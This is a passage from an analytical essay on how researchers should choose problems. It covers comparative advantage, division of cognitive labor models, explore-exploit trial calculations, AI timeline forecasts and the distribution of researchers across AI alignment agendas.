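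Now suppose each role has only one place, so a second person there adds nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and better at outreach. His personal fit is also lower in research, where he is half as productive as Carlie, than in outreach, where he is 57% as productive. But Carlie would give up 5 units by doing research instead of outreach, while Dave gives up only 3. Research is Dave's comparative advantage, the role in which he adds most to the group's total once Carlie's options are counted.

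The textbook version of comparative advantage gives the opposite answer because it compares ratios. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so Carlie has the comparative advantage in research. Ratios are the right guide when people can divide their time between tasks, but a post takes one whole person, however productive. Carlie is then better placed in outreach, where she produces 3 units more than Dave, than in research, where she produces 1 more. General ability makes no difference when one person compares two problems, but it matters again when posts are scarce.

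The answer also depends on how the two roles combine. According to 80,000 Hours, comparative advantage can arise from diminishing returns, when each extra person in a role adds less, or from complementarity, when each role makes the other more valuable. For example, an event needs marketing to draw an audience, and the marketing is useless without an event. When 80,000 Hours multiplies research by outreach to represent complementarity, it again finds that Dave should do research, but it gives him 3 units of outreach instead of the original 4. With 4, Carlie in research and Dave in outreach would produce 2 × 4 = 8, while swapping their roles would produce 7 × 1 = 7, so Dave should do outreach. Few people know whether contributions in their field add or multiply, so a comparative advantage as slight as Dave's isn't worth much.

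The best choice for Carlie or Dave also depends on what the other does. If Dave will take the outreach job whatever Carlie does, she would add nothing there and 2 units in research, so she should do research. The pair then produces 6 units instead of 8, but she can't prevent that alone.

Comparative advantage matters less when a group's skills match its needs. If a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, and half its members suit each role, everyone can take the role that suits them. If 70% suit research, some of them may have to do operations. 80,000 Hours adds, with some uncertainty, that comparative advantage may also matter less in large populations, where adding one person to a role barely changes the value of adding another.

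### Dividing a field

Nobody in a large field can compare every pair of people, but a simple model gives a rule for the whole group. Suppose that n equally productive researchers on an agenda produce a value of

w log n

where w is a weight that reflects how valuable the agenda is, and the logarithm is natural. Every doubling of n adds the same amount, so returns diminish. One more researcher adds about w/n, the derivative of w log n. If w/n is higher on one agenda than on another, moving someone there raises the total. The best split therefore has the same w/n everywhere, which means that the number of people on each agenda is proportional to its weight:

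n = total number of researchers × w ÷ (sum of all the weights)

If 140 researchers are divided among three agendas, A, B and C, with weights of 9, 4 and 1, the best split is 90, 40 and 10. At that split, one more person would add the same value, 0.1 units, to any agenda, so fit alone should decide which one a researcher chooses. A researcher who would be 10% more productive on C than on A should work on C, even though A has nine times the weight.

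Now suppose A has become fashionable and the split is 120, 15 and 5.

| Agenda | Weight | Best number | Actual number | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 90 | 120 | 0.075 |
| B | 4 | 40 | 15 | 0.267 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.200 |

Someone working on A should now move to B unless she is more than about 3.6 times as productive on A as on B (0.267 ÷ 0.075). The evidence on match suggested that researchers are typically 1.2 to 1.5 times as productive on the problem that suits them better, so in this model nearly anyone on A would add more by moving to B, even if B suits them less. The poor split wastes the work of about 19 of the 140 researchers, because 121 in the right proportions would produce as much.

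But they shouldn't all move. Once 16 people have gone from A to B, the required advantage falls below 1.5, and people with a moderately better fit for A should stay. If 60 people moved at once, B would be so crowded that the field would be hardly better off. Ideally, the people who would lose the smallest share of their output by leaving A should move first. Their general ability doesn't matter here, because the model has no fixed number of posts.

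The figure of 3.6 depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If n researchers produced w√n instead of w log n, the best split would be proportional to the squares of the weights, or roughly 116, 23 and 1. The actual split of 120, 15 and 5 would then be fairly close to the best one, and a researcher would need to be only about 1.3 times as productive on A to justify staying. So with the same number of people on each problem, it could be worth giving up a lot of fit or almost none, and there is little evidence about which curve describes a real field.

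The logarithm also makes the first few researchers on any agenda extremely valuable, however little weight the agenda has. That is clearly wrong for an agenda that can't work, and probably wrong for one that needs a large team before it produces anything. An empty field may be a neglected opportunity, or people may have looked at it and given up.

### Why a field needs people on the less promising idea

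Philosophers of science have studied the related question of whether some researchers should work on an idea that everyone agrees is less likely to be right. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a morning in 1787 when the evidence favours the phlogiston theory, an old account of burning, over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49. At noon an experiment reverses the odds. If every chemist worked on the likelier theory, they would all switch theories at noon. Someone in charge of all the chemists would surely keep some working on each theory.

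Kitcher gives a real example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could be large enough to move continents, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. This may have been unreasonable given the evidence they had, but geology benefited from their work because the theory turned out to be largely right.

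To make the argument precise, Kitcher describes N chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either from X-ray photographs or by building models. If n people use a method, their chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed. The field's chance is then the sum of the two, and the best number of people to put on X-rays is

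n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, p₁ is 0.6 for X-rays, and p₂ is 0.3 for model-building. The best split is 53 people on X-rays and 47 on models, which gives the field an 89.4% chance of success. If all 100 used X-rays, the chance would be only 60%, because the last 50 would add almost nothing.

The field still has to get 47 people to use the method they think is worse. Kitcher suggests that ambition may do it. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the discoverer. Building models is less likely to succeed than using X-rays, but a chemist who does it competes with fewer people for the prize. Chemists will switch methods until nobody gains by switching, which happens when the number using each method is roughly proportional to its chance of success. In the example, selfish chemists end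 up with 68 on X-rays and 32 on models, which gives the field an 88.7% chance of success, almost as high as a perfect planner could achieve.

The same mechanism would work in the model with agendas A, B and C. If each agenda carried a fixed amount of credit proportional to its weight w, split equally among the n people working on it, people seeking credit would compare w/n. Since w/n is also the marginal value, they would divide themselves among the agendas in exactly the right proportions. Real credit isn't proportional to value, though, particularly if it comes from citations.

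Kitcher also shows how the mechanism can fail. Some methods achieve little until enough people use them, so a single chemist who switches away from X-rays gains nothing, and everybody stays. A laboratory head who can move a whole group at once may solve this, which Kitcher counts in favour of some autocracy. He leaves out differences in talent. With these included, the people best suited to model-building would move first, but some of the 47 might still have to use the method that suits them less.

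Much of the reward in science is credit for being first. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this convention helps distribute scientists efficiently among research programmes. It rewards the first discoverer at the expense of everyone else, however close they were. If a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society, rewarding it little makes sense, even though it looks unfair, because scientists then have less reason to join a programme where others will probably make the discovery first.

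*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence takes the reliability of findings for granted, and argues that a rule that gives the second team little or nothing discourages replication. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) also considers ways the rule might fail to distribute people well.

The races over promising proteins that Hill and Stein studied suggest that rewarding researchers with credit leaves too many of them on popular projects. In Kitcher's model, too, the prize puts 68 people on X-rays when 53 would be best.

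### Explorers and followers

Researchers also differ in whether they extend work that has already succeeded or try approaches nobody has tried. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates this with a map of 10,201 squares, each of which stands for one way of researching a topic. A square's height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the map is flat, but it has two hills. Simulated scientists start on the flat part and move one square at a time.

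In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, "controls" climb when they can and ignore everyone else, "followers" prefer squares that others have visited, and "mavericks" avoid those squares. Mavericks did far better than the other two types. A group of 400 mavericks visited 90% of the valuable squares in 200 rounds, while 400 followers visited only 17% in 1,000 rounds. Adding 10 mavericks to the 400 followers raised the total to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers to discover more, and they recommended having a few mavericks among many followers.

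Programming errors produced much of this result. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, although the rule required it to be higher. A lone follower on flat ground therefore moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. The table shows how groups of ten performed before and after Alexander and colleagues corrected the rules. The times are averages for the groups that found both peaks.

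| Strategy | Found both peaks, original | Average rounds, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Mavericks no longer had any clear advantage in finding the peaks, and their stimulating effect on followers disappeared. A hundred followers covered 23% of the valuable squares on their own and 21% with 50 mavericks among them, so the mavericks made all the extra discoveries in mixed groups.

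Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that a group of only mavericks did best in Weisberg and Muldoon's figures, so the figures didn't support mixing mavericks with followers. Weisberg and Muldoon had argued that being a maverick costs more, but their simulation didn't include costs. Thoma also thought the simulated followers were unrealistic, because real scientists build on successful work without repeating it.

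Thoma therefore replaced followers with "extractors", who look for unvisited squares next to other people's best discoveries, and mavericks with "explorers", who keep as far from others as they can. When everyone could see and move only one square, explorers still did better without extractors. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, while an even mixture had found 8%. Thoma attributes this to the extractors' short range, which meant they seldom noticed a successful explorer or managed to follow one. Once everyone could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best.

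At a range of ten squares, each extractor found more than four times as much as each explorer. An explorer who judged herself by her own discoveries would want to become an extractor, but the group would progress more slowly if every explorer switched. She is in much the same position as Dave, who adds most to the total in the role where he produces least. Thoma suggests that explorers therefore need extra rewards, such as prestige or grants for novel work.

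These simulations are weak evidence about how many real scientists should explore. None of the simulated scientists has a talent for one kind of work, and the results depend on the shape of the map. A researcher rarely knows which kind of map her field resembles. On a map with two smooth hills, it makes sense to search near a success. Alexander and colleagues also tried much more rugged maps, on which a small change in approach could have almost any effect, and found that adopting other people's improvements made essentially no difference to the final result.

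### Following fit into an area one ranks lower

So far everyone has agreed about what is valuable. When people disagree, a researcher may have reason to follow fit even into an area she considers less important. Suppose the statistician thinks that a researcher of average productivity produces 3 units of value working on antibiotic resistance and 1 working on crops, while a microbiologist she knows thinks the reverse. Her fit is 3 for crops and 1.5 for resistance, and his is 1.5 for crops and 3 for resistance. The table shows the value of their combined work as she sees it.

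| | He works on crops | He works on resistance |
|---|---|---|
| She works on resistance | 6 | 13.5 |
| She works on crops | 4.5 | 12 |

If each works on the problem they consider more important, she counts a total of 6 units. If they swap, she counts 12, because resistance gets a much better researcher. The microbiologist's total also doubles, because crops get a much better researcher too, so they don't need to settle which problem matters more.

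But by her standards she loses 1.5 units by moving to crops, whatever he does. He has the same incentive to stay where he is and let her move. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating even though both would gain if they both cooperated. Since his move is worth 7.5 units to her, she should move only if doing so makes his move at least 20 percentage points more likely (1.5 ÷ 7.5).

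A firm agreement between two people might achieve that. A general belief that people should choose the problems that suit them probably won't, unless many others act on it and would notice if she didn't. The agreement is also hard to reverse. If he loses interest after three years, she will already have spent those years becoming a crop researcher.

80,000 Hours describes how two people coordinated in its early days. Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt were both considering whether to run the organisation or take well-paid jobs and donate to it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though, leaving Matt's options aside, he might have had more impact by earning money to donate. Coordination was very easy in this case because they knew each other, wanted the same thing and had only one post to fill.

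Most people don't know who else is available. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a forum post about recruitment at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes job candidates who think they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and conclude that they should stay there. They haven't considered what others need, and a charity may have more use for a mediocre graphic designer. The post recommends that people apply anyway and let the hiring manager compare the candidates, because only the manager knows who else has applied.

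That is good advice about jobs, but a manager wants to fill the post and may not know what the other candidates would do instead. 80,000 Hours suggests asking about this directly. Suppose the statistician would produce 10 units in a post and the next candidate would produce 8. If the next candidate would produce 7 units elsewhere, the statistician adds 10 − 8 + 7 = 9 by taking the post. If the next candidate would produce only 1 unit elsewhere, she adds 3. She should compare that figure with what she would add in her own next-best job.

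Research topics often have no hiring manager, so a doctoral student who picks a question may never learn who would have taken it up if she hadn't. She can count the groups already working on it, but that count is a poor guide to who is about to join them. Other people can see the same shortage of researchers, and it may have ended by the time she has retrained. 80,000 Hours advises people to ask whether a shortage will last before they respond to it.

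Researchers can also easily compare themselves with the wrong people. If most of the statistician's friends are statisticians, she may think her skills are ordinary, even though hardly anyone in resistance research has them. 80,000 Hours mentions Greg Lewis, a doctor looking for a new direction, who thought he had a comparative advantage in studying biological risks partly because few other researchers in the effective altruism community had medical training.

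Reliable information about other people is scarce, so 80,000 Hours recommends that a researcher first rank her options by impact and fit as if nobody else would respond to her choice, and then adjust the ranking only as far as the evidence about others allows. In a field of several hundred strangers, the adjustment will usually be small unless one agenda is plainly overcrowded. In a laboratory with two students and two open projects, the supervisor can ask both students how they would do on each and choose the better arrangement, even if one student gets the project that suits them less.

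## When is it worth trying a problem before committing?

When a supervisor asks two students how well they would do on each of two projects, the students can only guess about a project they have never worked on. They could find out by trying it, but that takes time away from work they already know they can do. Computer scientists call this the explore-exploit tradeoff. Exploring means spending time to learn which option is best, and exploiting means working on whichever option looks best now.

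### What a trial is worth

Suppose the statistician took the crop job, where her work is worth 10 units a year, counting both the value of the problem and her fit with it. She thinks she has a 30% chance of producing 20 units a year on antibiotic resistance and a 70% chance of producing only 4. That averages 8.8, so if she had to choose one problem for good, she should stay with crops.

But she could work on resistance for half a year first. If that told her for certain which case she was in, she would stay on resistance 30% of the time and return to crops 70% of the time. From then on she would produce 13 units a year on average (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10). With T years of work left, including the trial, her total would be

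0.5 × 8.8 + 13 × (T − 0.5) = 13T − 2.1

Staying with crops gives 10T units over T years, so the trial is better if she has more than 0.7 years left. Over five years, the trial gives her about 63 units instead of 50.

The trial is worthwhile even though resistance is worse on average, because she can leave if it goes badly. It would be worth much less if she were less uncertain. If resistance would yield either 13 units (30% chance) or 7, the average is still 8.8, but the trial raises her five-year total only to 53. A long career makes a trial more valuable because she bears the loss from it once and benefits every year afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* therefore recommends exploring mainly early on, and testing paths that might be much better than the current one, are very uncertain, and can be learned about quickly.

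The narrower spread is probably more realistic for two problems of similar value, since personal fit usually makes only a modest difference to output. A twofold gain would usually require the new problem to be more valuable as well as a better fit, and six months of work may not reveal whether it is more valuable.

### Switching costs and unclear results

Moving between problems also takes time. Suppose she loses 2.5 units with each move, the equivalent of three months of crop work. She moves once if resistance suits her and twice if it doesn't, so she loses an average of 4.25 units.

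The trial could also mislead her. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not resistance suits her. It will look favourable 38% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and when it does, there is a 63% chance that resistance suits her. She should still switch after a favourable result.

| Half-year trial | Average yearly output afterwards | Years needed to pay off | Total over five years |
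|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, free moves | 13 | 0.7 | 63 |
| Always right, costly moves | 13 | 2.1 | 59 |
| 80% right, free moves | 11.6 | 0.9 | 56 |
| 80% right, costly moves | 11.6 | 3.5 | 52 |
| No trial | 10 | – | 50 |

If the trial were right less than 58% of the time, it would be worthless, because resistance would look worse than crops even after a favourable result, and she would go back to crops either way.

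If the spread is the narrower 13 or 7, each move subtracts from her total, and the trial is always right, she would end five years with 49, slightly less than if she had never tried. It would take almost six years for her total to catch up. Somebody with thirty years of work ahead should still do the trial, but somebody with a five-year horizon should look for a quicker test.

All of this assumes that she can go back to her crop post. If the post disappears when she leaves, she loses the option that made the trial worthwhile. 80,000 Hours warns that academia is especially hard to re-enter, and suggests trying the more reversible option first.

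It also argues that finding a path twice as good could justify spending up to half a career on the search, but this holds only if the search is certain to succeed. With a 30% chance of success and no useful output while searching, the limit falls to 23% of a career. 80,000 Hours' practical advice is that people focused on impact might make exploration a top priority for 5–20% of their careers, or two to eight years.

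That range is partly a judgement about how far to depart from the secretary problem, a mathematical puzzle in which candidates arrive one at a time and an employer must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer has the best chance of hiring the best candidate by rejecting the first 37% and then hiring the next one who is better than all of them. But the puzzle assumes that exploring takes no time or effort, that the second-best candidate is no better than the worst, and that the employer can't return to an earlier candidate. None of these conditions holds exactly for researchers, so 37% isn't much of a guide.

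### Exploring before a run of successes

Some evidence suggests that successful scientists explore first and then concentrate. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) studied hot streaks, periods when a person produces several unusually successful works close together. It covered 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and measured their success by auction prices, audience ratings and citations over ten years, respectively.

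For scientists, they grouped each person's papers into topics according to shared references. They then measured how widely the person's work was spread in a given period:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log n

Here n is the number of papers and each p is the share of those papers on one topic. Someone with eight papers scores 0 if they are all on one topic, 1/3 if they are split evenly between two, and 1 if each is on a different topic. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak. He scored 0.25 during the streak, when he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the work that won him a Nobel Prize.

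Liu and colleagues compared real careers with copies in which they placed the start of the streak at random. In all three professions, people's work was more varied than expected before a streak and more concentrated during it. A shift from exploring to concentrating raised the chance that a streak would begin by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These are relative increases, so an artist's 10% chance would become about 12%. The chance was lower than usual when people explored without then concentrating, or concentrated without exploring first.

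As with specialisation in biomedicine, though, success may cause scientists to concentrate on a topic, and papers that follow up a major result will also attract citations. Scientists were less likely to settle on the most cited of the topics they had explored, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the result that made them concentrate could have been the first paper of the streak.

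Liu and colleagues call the effect modest and the evidence correlational. Their sample contains only people with long careers, so it leaves out those who explored, found nothing and quit. They also defined exploring relative to each person's own average, so it often means working on more of one's usual topics at once, a much smaller step than the statistician's move to resistance.

It isn't clear that the pattern favours any particular age. Contrary to earlier work, *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found hot streaks more common early and late in careers. It suggests that mid-career researchers may struggle to find time for both exploring and concentrating.

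### A ladder of cheap tests

A half-year trial is an expensive way to learn that a problem is a bad fit. 80,000 Hours recommends a ladder of tests, beginning with the cheapest and reconsidering after each:

1. Read about the area (2–5 hours).
2. Talk to someone who works in it, and to a friend who can give an outside view (2 hours each).
3. Talk to three more people in the area and read a book or two (20 hours).
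4. Do a relevant project, such as volunteering or a side project (1–4 weeks).
5. Take a placement, internship or degree (2–24 months).

The first three steps take less than 30 hours. For the statistician, the fourth could be reanalysing a public dataset on resistant infections.

In the narrower case, going straight to a half-year trial left her with 49 units instead of 50. Suppose she first spends two weeks on a project that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and continues to the half-year trial only if the result looks favourable. Her expected total rises to about 51, because she usually avoids what she would lose by moving when resistance would not have suited her.

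Screening can backfire when the possible gain is large. If resistance might yield 20 units, the same two-week project lowers her total from 59 to 58, because it wrongly rules out a very good option 30% of the time. So a weak test shouldn't rule out a problem that could be outstanding. 80,000 Hours prefers a similar strategy of ranking paths by how they would go in the best tenth of scenarios, trying the top one, and moving on if it isn't on track.

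80,000 Hours says to stop testing when the best guess stops changing or the time budget runs out. The time budget is the safer rule for research, since a guess may stop changing only because the tests reveal little.

### What a short project can reveal

A few weeks of work on a problem can show a statistician whether usable data exist, which skills she lacks, and whether she can bear the daily routine. It might also show whether she has ideas of her own, but only if she chooses the question. If a supervisor gives her a well-defined task, the trial mainly shows whether she can carry it out.

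It is much harder to learn how productive she would be in the long run. In the hiring studies that 80,000 Hours cites, work-sample tests (short graded projects resembling the job) had a correlation of only 0.33 with performance. A test with that correlation would identify the better of two people about 61% of the time, and some of that accuracy reflects general ability. Half a year of real research should reveal more, but 80% accuracy may still be optimistic.

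Early work in a new area also tends to be weaker, as the pivot penalty suggests, so she should compare her first results on resistance with other beginners' work rather than her own usual work on crops. Otherwise, if newcomers produce 60% of what they eventually will, a problem on which she would reach 13 units a year would look like one on which she would reach only 7.8. 80,000 Hours suggests looking at the rate of improvement, which it thinks probably predicts long-term success better than current performance does.

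Luck also makes it harder to judge a researcher's fit from a single project. A promising dataset may turn out to be full of errors, while an easy question or a helpful group may make her look brilliant. She may not have that group's help on later projects.

It helps to decide beforehand what would count as failure. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* suggests reviewing a plan every 6 to 24 months, or committing to reconsider an academic career if one hasn't published a certain number of papers by a set date. Otherwise people tend to stay too long. *Career exploration* describes an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in which 22,500 people who couldn't decide on a big change flipped a coin. Those who made an important change were later 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. This is a reason to take half-hearted commitment seriously as a sign to leave, though Levitt measured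 happiness, not the quality of anyone's work.

### If AI will soon do most research

The value of a trial depends on how many years of useful work remain, and some forecasters think people who research AI have very few. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than the best human team and no AI. Previously, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had given even odds of it happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects similar changes of mind and the views of many sceptics.

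Such a milestone needn't make human research worthless immediately. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. She notes that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. These forecasts are also only for AI research, and research that depends on growing bacteria may take longer to automate.

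A researcher who is unsure of the horizon should consider several possible dates rather than plan around one. Suppose the statistician's work is equally likely to stop mattering after one year or after ten. If switching problems reduces her output and the trial always gives the right result, trying resistance loses her 3.4 units in the short case and gains her 23.7 in the long one. She should try it unless a unit of work is worth at least seven times as much in the short case as in the long one.

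The case for committing early is that work done sooner may count for more. In a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, tlevin argues that if powerful AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its risks, and researchers will know better which companies and techniques to focus on. The post considers a two-year master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. It uses rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. On these estimates, taking the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45), slightly more than the 60 (15 + 45) for starting work immediately. If work before 2029 counts three times as much, the degree loses by 63 to 90.

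The result is fragile because the degree stops being worthwhile once early work counts just 1.2 times as much as later work. tlevin concedes that the threefold figure may be totally wrong.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the opposing case. A longer horizon gives people time to gain resources and understand the problem better. The paper also estimates that, assuming AI doesn't seize control, the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI takes over AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027. A person would therefore have more impact in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 30–50% more there. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced researchers who can start immediately.

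Benjamin Todd, in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, likewise distinguishes between established people and students. A new student may not graduate before the short scenario plays out, but in a longer one, ten years of experience could make her 10 or 100 times as able to help. He suggests that most people plan for a horizon somewhat longer than the shortest plausible one. He also argues for acting early, because someone who prepares for the short scenario and turns out to be wrong can probably still find something useful to do. This argument is weaker for anyone who leaves a career that is hard to re-enter.

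Short AI timelines don't necessarily favour problems that researchers can finish quickly. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete agenda to AIs doing research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This would help only if the agenda was a good one, but the possibility weakens the case for abandoning a slow problem that suits someone well.

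80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* recommends that people who already have some experience spend 20–200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Two hundred hours is about five weeks of full-time work, so this approach keeps the quick steps and drops the long placement. A student who can't yet do much useful research gives up less by exploring for longer, and has more years to benefit if AGI arrives later than forecast.

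## How should people be spread across alignment agendas?

An alignment researcher choosing an agenda needs to know how many people already work on it, because each additional person usually adds less than the one before. Nobody has exact figures, but two estimates from late 2025 give rough ones.

### Where people work now

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety and another 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical areas. McAleese listed about 70 technical organisations and used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research to guess how many people there worked on safety. The largest groups did general empirical work, language-model safety and interpretability.

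The count is probably too low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese had consistently revised past figures upwards, and suggested the true number could be 50–100% higher. The count also leaves out many people who work on safety only some of the time. In an earlier forum discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations.

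There doesn't seem to be a full count of the field for 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, lists one as missing information. McAleese estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year, which would give about 760 FTEs by the end of 2026. But according to the review, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If four in five of them found full-time technical jobs in the field, the number of technical staff would more than triple in a year. Presumably many don't find such jobs, some attend several programmes, and the headcounts miss others.

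The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives estimates for individual agendas, which the table totals by area. The last column shows the midpoint of each area's range divided by the midpoint for theory. The midpoints are geometric means (the square root of the product of the two ends) because the ranges are so wide.

| Area | Estimated FTEs | Size relative to theory |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training | Over 500 | At least 16 |
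| Interpretability (14 agendas) | 384–934 | 19 |
| Evaluations (12 agendas) | 361 or more | At least 11 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI (4 agendas) | 20–80 | 1.3 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 1 |
| Theory (8 agendas) | 14–73 | 1 |
| Control | 5–50 | 0.5 |

These totals are even rougher than McAleese's. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. According to their *Methodology* page, the same person can appear under several agendas. This probably inflates the interpretability total most, because interpretability has so many overlapping entries. The review has no estimate for agent foundations or for debate between AI systems, so the theory and supervision totals are too low.

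### What would make this spread the right one?

Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of the people on an agenda adds a fixed amount of value, and the best split assigns people to agendas in proportion to those amounts. Going by the midpoints, the present split between interpretability and theory is ideal only if doubling the number of interpretability researchers would add 19 times as much value as doubling the number of theorists. For the split between control and theory to be ideal, doubling the number of control researchers would have to add only half as much value as doubling the number of theorists.

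Those weights are hard to reconcile with the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. The experts they surveyed rated control well above embedded agency, a theoretical area, and rated embedded agency about the same as breaking networks down into features and circuits.

The ratio of 19 to 1 could easily be wrong. Depending on which ends of the ranges one uses, there are 5 to 67 interpretability researchers per theorist. If agent foundations has another 20 people, the midpoint falls from 19 to about 12. If each interpretability researcher also appears under two agendas on average, it falls further, to about 6. The weights that would justify a 19-to-1 split also depend on the rule for returns. If value grows with the square root of the number of people, that split is ideal when interpretability has only 4.3 times the weight of theory.

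The figures suggest that theory and control have too few people, but they don't prove it. Nobody chose this spread by weighing the agendas against each other. People go where there are jobs, mentors and questions they can make progress on, and AI companies pay for some of the work because it also improves their products.

### What employers want

Surveys of employers are another possible guide to where people are needed. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, interviewed 31 people for MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. They divided researchers into three types:

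- Connectors link theory with experiments, and use original ideas about the whole problem to decide which experiments are worth running.
- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next.
- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but contribute most as managers, communicators and organisers.

In 2024, safety teams at the big AI companies wanted iterators most, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations also wanted iterators, while those with 10 to 30 staff most needed amplifiers. Hardly any organisations were looking for connectors, though many MATS applicants hoped to become connectors. Most small organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea and have little use for someone with a different one.

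MATS Research did another 23 interviews in late 2025. Employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. That is a forecast, and the people interviewed in 2024 had disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the first report had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the report's three types still seemed useful.

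The 2025 interviews also found that the main constraint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations that can't train newcomers hire only people who need little supervision, so junior researchers struggle to get the experience they need to become senior. Money doesn't quickly solve this shortage. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money for a team several times larger but couldn't find the people. METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article.

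*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many admit fewer people than they have room for. The field can be short of talent and still turn away many applicants if employers need experience that most applicants lack.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 leaders for 80,000 Hours, and several thought a talented person with one to three years of relevant experience could get hired after a short course or fellowship. But these leaders made an exception for technical AI research, so they don't really contradict the MATS interviews. The people they found hardest to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field.

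Job advertisements show a similar variety. Of 3,654 AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours board between March 2023 and March 2026, 43% required research skills, 24% policy skills and 19% information security skills. At the large AI developers, 49% of the jobs required information security skills and 37% required research skills. Fewer than 9% of leadership posts across all organisations required research skills. The job board does not include positions that employers fill privately, and its tags show only the main skills for each post.

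None of these sources breaks demand down by agenda, so they can help someone decide whether to become a research manager but not whether to study control or theory. Demand also differs from marginal value, because employers hire for the agendas they already have. Nobody advertises jobs on an agenda that no organisation has taken up, however valuable it might be. Even MATS Research, whose interviewees mostly wanted iterators, thinks training people who can set new agendas may have a higher expected value for the field.

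### Do people drift toward tractable problems?

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claims that alignment researchers are spread very badly across problems. He says most of them work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives, like a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He largely takes this for granted, linking to his arguments for it elsewhere, and tries to explain how it happened.

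His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its outputs are misleading. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob studies debate, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps both his enthusiasm and his funding. Funders can easily see Bob's progress but can hardly measure whether it reduces the danger from AI. As this happens across the field, most people end up working on easy problems.

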